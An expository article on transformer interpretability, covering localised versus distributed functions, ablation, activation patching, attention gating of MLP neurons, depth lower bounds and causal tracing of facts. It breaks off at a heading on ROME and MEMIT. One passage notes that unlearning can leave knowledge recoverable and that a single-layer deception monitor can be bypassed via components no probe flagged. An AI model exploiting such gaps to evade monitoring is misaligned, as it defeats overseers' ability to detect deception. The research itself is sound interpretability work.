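# Whether functions in deep transformers sit in one layer or are spread across depth, and how attention gates MLP computation

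## What it means for a function to sit in one layer or in several

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Most of it is a stack of layers that share one design but differ in their weights, the numbers learned in training. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of these models' inner workings, want to identify which layer does what, such as which one retrieves the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which one closes a bracket, and which one adds two numbers. A single layer might do each job, or several might share it, and some ways of sharing are hard to tell apart by experiment.

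### Inside a layer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and layers pass information to one another only through it.

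Each layer adds to the stream twice, first from its attention sublayer and then from its MLP sublayer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). The vector that a component adds is its write. If $h$ is the vector at some position when it enters a layer, the vector that leaves is

$$h' = h + a + m,$$

where $a$ is the attention write and $m$ the MLP write. The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each sublayer, which matters little here.

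The attention sublayer consists of heads that run side by side. A head at position $i$ gives a weight to every position up to and including $i$, by comparing the vector at $i$ with the vectors at those positions. It then passes the vectors through a fixed matrix, multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a head writes

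$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ determine which positions the head reads, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. Because the two are separable, a head can copy the same kind of content from very different positions, depending on the text.

The MLP sublayer consists of neurons, usually about four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Neuron $u$ has a direction $r_u$ that it reads, a nonlinear function $g$ and a direction $w_u$ that it writes:

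$$m = \sum_u g\big((h + a)\cdot r_u\big)\, w_u.$$

A neuron computes how far the current vector points along $r_u$, applies $g$, which in the simplest version turns negative values into zero, and adds $w_u$, scaled by the result, to the stream. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) distinguishes between using this mechanism to combine features already present at a position and using it to recall a fact that goes with them.

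Nothing in the formula for $m$ refers to any other position. Attention, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, point out, is the only part of the model that passes information between positions. Whatever an MLP uses from earlier tokens, some attention head must therefore have brought to its position, in the same layer or in an earlier one. The token "Tower" does not settle which tower the text is about. An MLP at that position can recall Paris only after attention has brought "Eiffel" there. And because $a$ sits inside the nonlinearity together with $h$, an attention write can also change which neurons respond at all. (GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that turns up in many of these experiments, runs the two sublayers side by side. Its MLPs read $h$ alone, so an attention write first reaches an MLP one layer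 later.)

Two properties of the residual stream allow a function to be spread over depth. First, what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so layer 30 can use what layer 3 added. Second, the model's output is linear in the final vector, because one last matrix turns that vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit for "Paris" is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP.

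### Four ways to divide the work

An imaginary 30-layer model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Deleting a layer means leaving out both of its writes, so the vector passes through unchanged.

Suppose first that the MLP in layer 12 recalls the fact. Attention in earlier layers has brought "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", and the MLP responds to the combination by writing a vector that represents Paris. An attention head in a later layer then copies that vector to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The function is *localised*, meaning that one layer does the essential computation, though others prepare its input and read its output. Deleting layer 12 makes the model lose the answer, while deleting layer 11 or 13 has little effect unless that layer does some of the preparing or reading.

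The recall may also take several steps. For example, layer 5 might identify the two words as a landmark, layer 12 might add facts about it, and layer 20 might select the city because that is the fact needed to complete the prompt. In this *serial distribution*, each step needs the result of the one before, so deleting any of the three layers makes the recall fail. Geva and colleagues found a similar sequence in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Early MLPs add facts about the subject at the position of its last token, the relation ("is in the city of") reaches the last position in the prompt, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching fact. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2, which has 48, and five in GPT-J, which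 has 28. The result is good evidence for an order of stages, but it doesn't show how many layers share a stage.

In *parallel distribution*, several layers each add part of the same result. Suppose layers 10, 11 and 12 each add 2 to the score of "Paris", and the best rival, "Rome", has a score of 3. Paris wins by 6 to 3 with all three layers and by 4 to 3 with one deleted, but if two are deleted the model outputs "Rome". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) report sums of this kind in Pythia-2.8b in *Summing Up the Facts*. Some attention heads raise the scores of words connected with the subject, whatever the prompt asks about it, while others raise the scores of words that fit the relation, whatever the subject. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the words connected with the subject include "Paris", "iron" and "Gustave", the words that fit the relation include "Pakistan",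 "China" and "Sudan", and "France" is in both groups. Most of the mechanisms they found cannot produce the answer alone.

Finally, layer 12 and layer 18 might each be able to supply "Paris" unaided. This is *redundancy*, where deleting either layer barely changes the answer but deleting both removes it. The second layer need not be active until the first is deleted. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of single attention sublayers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual prompts. In their first example, removing attention in layer 18 increased the contribution of attention in layer 20, which partly compensated for the removal. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that encourages backups by switching off parts of a network at random during training, so dropout does not explain the effect.

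Real models can mix the cases, and the literature uses "localised" more loosely than the definition above. The best-known localisation claim is in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Using a patching method called causal tracing, Meng, Bau and colleagues hypothesised that factual recall happens in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. This is a much narrower location than the whole model, but it still spans several layers. They proposed that the outputs of several middle MLPs accumulate and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. In the terms used here, that is a parallel stage inside a serial chain. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could equally well have stored a given fact.

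Deleting layers one at a time does not distinguish these cases. A localised function depends on other layers to prepare its input, so deleting one of those layers breaks it, just as deleting a step breaks a serial chain. A parallel sum with a large enough margin survives a single deletion, as a redundant pair does, at least if the experimenter only checks whether the model still answers "Paris". Measuring the score is more informative, because in the parallel case it drops by the deleted layer's share. Deleting layers in pairs provides further evidence.

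### Ablation and activation patching

Deletion is the crudest form of *ablation*, which means neutralising a component and measuring what changes. The experimenter has to replace the component's output with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

The simplest replacement for a component's output is zero. But zero may be far from the component's typical output, so later layers receive a vector unlike any in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Random noise has the same drawback, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes. The alternatives are the component's mean output over a set of prompts, or its output on one other prompt. Both keep the model closer to its normal range, but they remove only what varies across the prompts and keep what the prompts have in common. Suppose every prompt is about which city a landmark is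 in, and one layer registers that the answer should be a city. That layer will seem to do nothing under mean ablation, but may seem essential under zero ablation. Both results are correct, because zero ablation removes the layer's whole output and mean ablation removes only the part that varies across prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested such choices on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that they can change the conclusion a researcher draws.

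*Activation patching* makes a virtue of the second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for the running example goes like this:

1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and save its internal states.
2. Run it on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", but overwrite one state, say the MLP write of layer 12 at the last token of the landmark's name, with the saved one.
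3. See how far the scores have moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".
4. Repeat for every layer of interest.

A large shift means that the overwritten state carries information about which landmark it is. The two prompts share their language, their grammar and the request for a city, so the experiment can't detect layers that handle only those. Other pairs of prompts can be used to find layers or components with other functions. For example, patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds the components that determine which fact about the landmark the model gives.

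Copying a state from a wrong-answer run into a right-answer run tests whether the original state was necessary, while copying in the other direction tests whether the right-answer state is sufficient. If the answer needs both components A and B, spoiling either one breaks it, so the necessity test finds both, but restoring only one does nothing. If either component is enough, restoring either one works, and spoiling only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda connect the first pattern with components that depend on each other in series and the second with redundant backups. A researcher who runs only the necessity test will therefore tend to miss redundancy. Components that add their contributions in parallel should show partial effects in both tests.

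They also warn that a component can contribute to a function even when restoring its output does not recover the behaviour. In an invented two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron in the next layer responds to the two together. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output is not. The head still contributes, because the restored neuron state came from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Any state copied from a late layer likewise carries the results of all the layers before it.

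### Four questions about where

"Where does the model keep this fact?" runs together four questions, and each can have a different answer.

A function's location can mean the layer where an observer can *read the information out*. The usual tools are a probe, which is a small classifier trained on internal states, and the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a state from an earlier layer to see which words score highest. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens at the last token of the subject and counted how many of the fifty top-scoring words were related to the subject, judging by Wikipedia passages about it. In GPT-2, the share was about 4% for the average of the subject's raw token vectors and close to 50% in the middle and upper layers. Such a reading shows that the information is present by that layer, but it may have arrived much earlier, because what a layer writes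 persists in later layers. When Geva and colleagues switched off sublayers to find the source, the early MLPs mattered most. The model also may not use a fact that an observer can read out. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make this point about internal features in general in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, arguing that only an intervention, not correlation with a property, can show that a feature plays a causal role.

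The next question is where the model *computes* the information, meaning which layer's write first puts it there. Answering it takes interventions like those above, whose results do not always agree with readings of a layer's output. McGrath and colleagues measured both how much each layer's write contributes directly to the answer and how much ablating the layer weakens the answer. For most prompts and layers, ablation had a smaller effect than the direct contribution, because later layers made up for part of the loss. Without that compensation, ablation should have at least as large an effect, since it can also disrupt later layers.

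A fact's location can also mean where it is *stored*, that is, which weights hold it. Ordinary models come with no independent record of this against which to check a proposed location. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, created such a record by training models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the details of invented people, divided into six groups. They let each group's data change only its own 5% of the weights, chosen individually and at random from every layer except the last two. The models still learned many of the details. This shows that a model can recall a fact correctly when the weights that store it are scattered across almost its whole depth, though it does not show that ordinary training scatters facts this way.

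The last sense is where changing the model works. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that, surprisingly, knowing the layers where tracing places a fact is almost no help in predicting which layers are good ones to edit. They tentatively suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, which lets an edit in one layer override what others have built up.

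Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether successful edits show where a behaviour is located, using truthfulness as the behaviour. They started from an earlier method that uses probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and shifts their outputs. With that method's simple edits, the chosen heads clearly beat random ones. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, the chosen heads lost their advantage in the model's generated answers, and random heads often did as well. They also edited 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched fine-tuning the whole model, though none of the five heads had scored well on the probes. A successful edit at some location is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is located there.

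Even when the site where a fact is stored is known, it is not always the better place to intervene. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted synthetic facts through known sets of parameters, and their localisation score identified the right set almost perfectly (0.981 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The storage site was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Intervening on one option, a small set of added low-rank matrices, worked better in 35 of the 36 cases, wherever the fact was stored.

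*LACUNA* suggests that changing what a model outputs and removing what it has stored are separate achievements, and that location matters more for the second. Boglioni and colleagues tested three current methods for removing knowledge, and all three changed the weights holding the planted information barely more than other weights. The most precise scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, yet it suppressed the planted email addresses nearly as well as a simple procedure given the true location. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on other personal data, addresses came back in all cases, but least often after the procedure that targeted the right weights. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the best of the three current methods held up as well as that procedure.

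The question matters in practice because an edit that overrides a fact in one layer may leave the original in others. Unlearning, the removal of private or dangerous knowledge from a trained model, can fail in the same way if a second layer can supply what the first has lost. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes targeting the components that look up a fact. It argues that an adversary may find another way to extract knowledge that still reaches the residual stream. Monitoring has a similar weakness. A monitor that watches one layer for signs of deception, for example, depends on the assumption that the behaviour has to pass through that layer, but Wang and Veitch changed their model's truthfulness by intervening on heads that no probe had singled out.

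## How attention can switch MLP computations on and off

Attention can influence an MLP only by adding a vector to the MLP's input. This addition can switch computations on or off because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, which can make the effect of one part of that input depend on another.

### Pushing a neuron over its threshold

Because the residual stream is a sum, a neuron's *pre-activation*, the number that enters the nonlinearity, is a sum too. Let $r_u$ again be the direction that neuron $u$ reads, let $e$ be the token vector, let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the writes so far, including the attention write of the neuron's own layer, and let $b_u$ be the neuron's bias, a constant learned in training. Then

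$$z_u = r_u\cdot e + \sum_k r_u\cdot s_k + b_u.$$

Each earlier component has its own term. If an earlier neuron writes along $w_v$, its term is its activation times the fixed number $r_u\cdot w_v$. Elhage and colleagues call numbers like $r_u\cdot w_v$ virtual weights, because they link two layers directly although the model doesn't store them. The term for an attention head also depends on where the head attends, so the same head can contribute a lot in one text and nothing in another.

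ReLU, the simplest nonlinearity, turns negative values into zero. Imagine a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 that helps to recognise the Eiffel Tower. The token "Tower" contributes 0.6 to its pre-activation, and attention, which has brought "Eiffel" to the same position, contributes 0.9. Together they give 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5, and the neuron fires. Either one alone leaves the pre-activation below zero, so the neuron writes nothing. The outcome changes with the bias:

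| Output of the neuron | Bias −1 | Bias −0.5 | Bias 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token and attention | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Token only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Attention only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The *double difference* in the last row is the output with both inputs, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. If $f(t,a)$ is the output when the token contributes $t$ and attention contributes $a$, it is

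$$D = \big[f(t,a) - f(0,a)\big] - \big[f(t,0) - f(0,0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the token's effect with the attention write, and the second is its effect without the write. Attention gates the neuron if the two differ. With a bias of −1, the whole output is interaction. With a bias of 0, the neuron never drops below its threshold, and attention adds 0.9 whatever the token is. Gating can also be partial, as in the middle column, where half of the output is interaction.

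Attention can also switch a neuron off. If the bias is 0 and attention contributes −0.9, the token's contribution of 0.6 no longer activates the neuron, and the double difference is −0.6.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the connections between a model's components in a similar way. In an AND gate the receiving component needs all its inputs, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate the inputs sum. With two inputs, the double difference is positive for an AND gate, negative for an OR gate and zero for an ADDER gate. A single ReLU neuron cannot act as an OR for two inputs that both push it upwards, because its response never flattens out as the input grows. The team searched GPT-2 small for each kind of gate, on a task where the model must work out who receives a drink. The AND gates typically joined components with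 different jobs, and the OR gates almost always joined components with the same job, as one would expect of backups. The number of gates of each kind depended heavily on the search method, so the proportions are weak evidence about the model itself. These gates connect whole heads and MLPs, while the evidence of gating in single neurons comes from studies of particular circuits.

The double difference depends on how the experimenter removes an input. If they replace the token's contribution with an average of 0.5 instead of zero, the attention write alone produces 0.4 in the first column, and the double difference falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The result also depends on where they measure. The pre-activation is a plain sum, so it never shows an interaction, while a probability at the end of the model may show one even if every neuron involved only adds. The same test works for whole layers, with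 layers deleted instead of inputs, and the same cautions apply.

### Gated MLPs and normalisation

Many recent models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, use a different kind of neuron, SwiGLU, which has two read directions. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, define it, the neuron's activation is

$$\mathrm{Swish}(r_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(r_{\text{in}}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

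where $x$ is the residual stream after normalisation. The activation then scales the write direction, as before. Swish resembles ReLU, except that it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, to about −0.28 at the lowest.

Suppose attention contributes 3 to the gate's input and the token contributes 2 to the other factor. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7. Removing either contribution makes the activation zero, so the whole output again comes from their interaction, though this neuron has no bias to overcome. If attention contributes −3 instead, the activation is about −0.28, so the neuron is nearly off but its output has the opposite sign.

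In most cases the token and attention will each contribute to both readings. Let the token contribute $t_g$ to the gate and $t_i$ to the other reading, and let attention contribute $a_g$ and $a_i$. Where the gate readings are large enough for Swish to change them little, the double difference is

$$D \approx t_g a_i + a_g t_i.$$

This is zero only in special cases, such as when the two cross terms cancel. Some interaction is therefore normal in a SwiGLU model, and a nonzero double difference is unsurprising. The important quantity is its size relative to the neuron's whole output.

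Gerstner and Schütze describe neurons that could act as switches. In their example, the gate direction represents "the next token should be a verb", while the input direction (the other direction the neuron reads) and the write direction both represent the word "review". The neuron strengthens "review" as a prediction, but only when the next token should be a verb. If the model is predicting against "review", the neuron strengthens that instead. In the 12 models they studied, many neurons had gate and input directions at nearly right angles, so the two could carry different information. Yet in many of these neurons, both directions seemed to represent the same concept. They classified neurons by their weights alone, which cannot show whether attention supplies what one direction reads and the token supplies what the other reads.

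Normalisation adds a cruder form of gating. Before an MLP reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its overall size. For example, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 outputs 0.2 when the token contributes 1.2. An attention write at right angles to the neuron's read direction adds nothing to that sum. But if the write makes the whole vector 25% longer, the token's contribution shrinks to 0.96 and the neuron outputs zero. The same rescaling applies to every neuron in the layer, so this is a poor way to control a single one. In Llama and Gemma, the MLPs have no biases, so rescaling shrinks a neuron's whole input and cannot change its sign.

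Attention can switch MLP computations on and off without a component built for switching. Mixture-of-experts models do have such a component, a small learned network called a router, which scores several alternative MLPs at each position and runs only the highest-scoring few. Attention can affect these scores because the router reads the same residual stream that attention writes to, but the router determines which MLPs run. Other architectures multiply the output of attention by a learned gate before it reaches any MLP.

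### Selecting a computation or supplying its argument

The first ReLU example can be described in several ways besides saying that attention selects which computation the MLP performs. Attention can be said to lower the token's threshold from 1 to 0.1, to multiply the weight on the token by 2.5 (since 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5), or to supply the second argument of a fixed two-input function. All three descriptions give an output of 0.5.

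The same freedom exists for a whole MLP, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved. Let $c$ be what the MLP reads when some part of the context is missing, $c+\delta$ what it reads when that part is present, and $W$ the MLP's first weight matrix. Define

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,c^{\top}}{\lVert c\rVert^2}.$$

Then $(W+\Delta W)\,c = Wc + W\delta = W(c+\delta)$, so an MLP with the changed weights, given the input without the context, computes exactly what the original MLP computes with the context. If the context also reaches the output directly through the residual stream, a second correction is needed to account for it. The weight change has rank one, so it has a single read direction and a single write direction.

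*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to gated MLPs, where the gate and the other reading each need their own correction. In tests on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, a model given no context, but with corrections recomputed for every token, produced almost exactly the same scores as the original model with its prompt.

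This does not prove that context reprograms the MLP. Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never carries out the weight change, which is only mathematically equivalent to what it does. The equivalence holds for any weights, including those of an untrained model. It also holds for the neuron with a bias of 0, where attention only adds, so it cannot be evidence of gating. An equivalent description can also place a computation in a layer where the model does not perform it. For example, Goldwaser and colleagues note that the final layer alone could in theory absorb the whole effect of the context, although this causes problems in practice.

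The double difference doesn't have this weakness, because it compares outputs and gives the same answer under every description. But it treats the two inputs alike, so it can show that they interact, though not which is the switch and which is the argument. How the inputs vary across texts may help decide this. If attention brings one of two signals, say "French" or "English", and the token can be any of thousands of words, it is natural to say that attention selects the language and the token supplies the word. That is a judgement about which description is more useful, and the neuron's formula doesn't require it.

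### What has to come first

A layer can use only what earlier layers have written, and within a layer the MLP runs after attention. Attention reads each position as it was at the start of the layer, so an MLP's result can reach other positions only in the next layer or later.

Suppose a model has to name the country where Alan Turing was born. Layer 12 retrieves his birthplace, London, and layer 8 stores the fact that London is in the United Kingdom. Layer 8 can retrieve that fact when the prompt mentions London. In the Turing prompt, however, "London" appears in the residual stream only at layer 12, after layer 8 has run. The model needs a second copy of the London fact above layer 12, or a direct association between Turing and the United Kingdom. Otherwise, it can write out "London", which then passes through all the layers. Models sometimes fail such two-step questions even when they can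 answer each step separately.

So a model may benefit from holding the same function at two depths. Here each copy serves prompts that the other cannot, so the copies are not redundant, although a list of each layer's contents would look the same if they were. Deleting the lower copy does not affect the model's answer to the Turing question.

### How many layers composition needs

Theorists have used the ordering constraint to derive lower bounds on depth. *InfoFlow* (2026) gives the intuition that a single layer can compare each token with the rest of the sequence only once, whereas two layers can first find the relevant neighbours and then combine the results.

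Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied prompts that list two functions entry by entry, such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", and then ask for the profession of John's mother. Let each function have $n$ entries, and let a single layer have $H$ heads, each of which outputs $d$ numbers with $p$ bits of precision. If

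$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n,$$

the layer cannot answer every such question correctly. The right-hand side is the number of bits it takes to write down an arbitrary function with $n$ inputs and $n$ possible outputs. For a layer with 96 heads of 128 numbers each, at 16 bits, the left-hand side is about 198,000, and the theorem applies once the functions have more than roughly 14,000 entries. At 20,000 entries it guarantees an error rate of at least 10% on random functions.

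The proof involves three people. Faye knows $f$ (the professions), Grace knows $g$ (the mothers), and Xavier knows the question. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that the mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that Helen matters, so she has to send enough to describe all of $f$. If she sends fewer than $n\log_2 n$ bits, two functions must lead to the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about one of them for some question. An attention layer fits this setup because a head's output is a ratio of two sums over tokens. The tokens that list $f$ contribute only their share of each sum, a total of $H(d+1)p$ bits over all heads.

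The layer fails because attention has to look for "Helen" from a position that contains only "John". Peng and colleagues remark that $g$ hardly matters to the proof. The same argument shows that the layer can't look up even a single fact if the name to look up is not in the token where the answer must appear. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, show this with a simpler task, reading the bit at a given index in a string. If the last token gives the index, one small attention layer is enough. If the first token gives it and the answer is due at the end, a transformer needs two layers, the first of which can carry the index to the position where the lookup happens.

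Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a bound for deeper models. In their task, each of $L$ functions takes the result of the one before, and all but the first also take a number supplied at the end of the prompt. A model with $L+1$ layers can do this with a size that grows only as a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. A model with $L$ layers fails if

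$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

so its size has to grow as a power of $n$ itself. The proof again uses people who exchange messages, with one round for each layer. The function to apply last stands first in the prompt and is by far the longest. Whoever holds it answers questions from those further on but remembers nothing of them afterwards, just as a token's vector in a language model takes in nothing from later tokens. After each round, a large set of possible functions would still have produced exactly the same messages. When the rounds run out, that set still contains two functions that require different answers.

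These theorems establish that some tasks need serial steps, but they are far from describing trained models, partly because of the sizes involved. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so at the width in the example above, the second theorem would apply only to prompts of more than $10^{1300}$ tokens. That theorem compares rates of growth and sets no practical limit on any existing model.

Both proofs also assume that the functions are given in the prompt. They allow the MLP to be any function, and such an MLP could store every fact about Turing and London and combine them in one step. The bounds therefore limit what attention can carry, but they don't settle how many layers a transformer needs to recall facts from its weights. Work on other tasks does address the step after attention. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, studies the task of deciding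 whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, and shows that as the string grows, one layer needs either more heads or a more complicated function after attention.

A minimum number of steps also doesn't determine how a model with dozens of layers arranges them. The model may do each step in one layer or spread it over ten, and it may skip a step by memorising the final answer. The bounds also depend on the architecture. According to Chen, Peng and Wu, about $\log L$ layers are enough if every token can attend to every other, and a single layer is enough if the model writes out its intermediate results. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) and *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) propose altered attention mechanisms that overcome the one-layer limit. For standard attention, Kozachinskiy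 and colleagues list as an open question whether any bound for several layers holds without a limit on numerical precision. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues point out in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) that nearly all known bounds of this kind rely on counting messages. This method needs messages of limited length.

Some evidence suggests that these limits also apply to trained models at much smaller sizes. Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained small models to read a bit at a given position in a string of length up to 64. One-layer transformers never learned the task when the position came before the string. In the cases where a small solution exists in theory, 158 of 160 runs reached perfect accuracy with the best position encoding. But these models learned a single artificial task, which is very different from learning to predict text.

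### MLP neurons rewritten as attention heads

In the theorems, attention moves information and the MLP computes with it, but attention could do both. Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that an attention head can exactly reproduce an ordinary MLP neuron if the neuron's nonlinearity is Swish.

Their construction adds one special token to the text. The head at each position may attend only to that position and to the special token. If the neuron's pre-activation is $z$, the head scores its own position 0 and the special token $-z$. The softmax, which turns scores into attention weights that sum to one, then gives its own position a weight of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The head reads the value $z$ there and 0 from the special token, so the weighted sum is

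$$\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which is $\mathrm{Swish}(z)$. The head then writes this amount along the neuron's write direction. Rescaled versions of Swish come close to ReLU and to GeLU, another common choice, but the theorem doesn't cover SwiGLU neurons with their two read directions.

Rewriting a model this way takes one attention head per MLP neuron. GPT-3 has 96 heads and 49,152 neurons in each layer, so the rewritten model would need more than five hundred times as many heads. The heads also need an unusual restriction on where they may attend. Huben and Morris show how to build that restriction into the weights, but they expect the result to train badly.

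Attention can in principle compute anything an MLP can, but an MLP cannot replace attention because it cannot fetch information from another position. If a trained model recalls facts in its MLPs, the reason must therefore be efficiency and what training finds, and we have to look inside the model to learn whether it recalls facts there.

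## Tracing and editing facts

Most of this research has used short factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which have one right answer and name a subject that researchers can alter. Researchers developed the main methods in 2022 and 2023 on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J. Since 2025, others have repeated some of the experiments on Llama and Qwen models, with partly different results.

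### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which noise takes the place of a second subject. Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, they saved all the model's internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the token vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer.
3. In the restored run, they added the noise again but put one saved state back, at one position and one layer, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

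The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single residual-stream vector raised this probability most in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to output the answer there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15.

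That vector is the sum of everything written up to layer 15, so we can't tell from it which layer wrote the useful part. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the output of one sublayer at a time, which had almost no effect. They then restored the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention sublayers together. At the last token of the subject, restoring ten MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten attention outputs recovered only 1.6. This is the main evidence for the claim that middle-layer MLPs recall facts.

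The best window of MLPs ran from layer 13 to layer 22, a fifth of the model. Restoring a whole window makes it hard to tell how many layers are involved. If one MLP produced the entire effect, every window that contained it would recover the same amount, and the graph would show a plateau ten layers wide. If ten neighbouring MLPs each contributed a tenth, the graph would show a peak. But a peak could also come from averaging over many facts, each with its own plateau in a slightly different place.

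The failure of the single restorations is more informative. If one MLP did the essential computation, restoring its write should have brought the answer back. If the MLPs formed a serial chain, restoring the last step should also have worked, because a write saved from the clean run already reflects the earlier steps. The failure is therefore evidence for the parallel accumulation that Meng and colleagues proposed, but not proof, because a write can supply a good share of the score an answer needs and still barely change a low probability.

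The averages also hide differences between facts. When the researchers picked the best window separately for each prompt, the probability rose to 23.6%, close to the clean value, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed location. Picking the maximum after seeing the results inflates the first figure, but some of the gap probably reflects real variation in where the useful writes are. The decisive token also varies between facts; for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

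Meng and colleagues found further evidence for the role of the MLPs by restoring a state at the last subject token while holding the MLP writes there at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. The MLPs somewhere between these layers must therefore turn a representation of the name into one that yields the answer. Holding the attention writes fixed instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

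### Tracing newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues traced facts in 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In the GPT and Llama models, early MLPs at the last subject token again had large effects. In the Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention at that token also had a large effect. They concluded that these models store a substantial part of their facts in attention.

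Their other tests leave room for doubt. Holding the most influential attention layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B at corrupted values reduced the restoration effect by only 8%, while doing the same to MLP layers reduced it by 84%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the reductions were 11% and 89%. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can bypass a blocked attention sublayer, and they ran a harsher test that zeroed five consecutive sublayers at a time. In that test, blocking early attention in the Qwen models did sharply reduce the share of subject-related words among the model's top 50.

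These results would also occur if early attention only assembled the name, for example by bringing "Eiffel" to "Tower". Restoring the attention output would then give the MLPs a clean name, and zeroing it would leave them with only part of the name. The results therefore show that Qwen models need early attention for recall, but not that they store facts in it.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits this reading. It traced four models, including Qwen and Dream. Dream started from Qwen's weights but learned to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. In all four models, the main early effect came from MLPs in the early to middle layers, at the last subject token. In Qwen and Dream, early attention made a secondary contribution. Here too, restoring a single layer had little effect, so the researchers had to restore windows of layers.

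### Rewriting a fact: ROME and MEMIT

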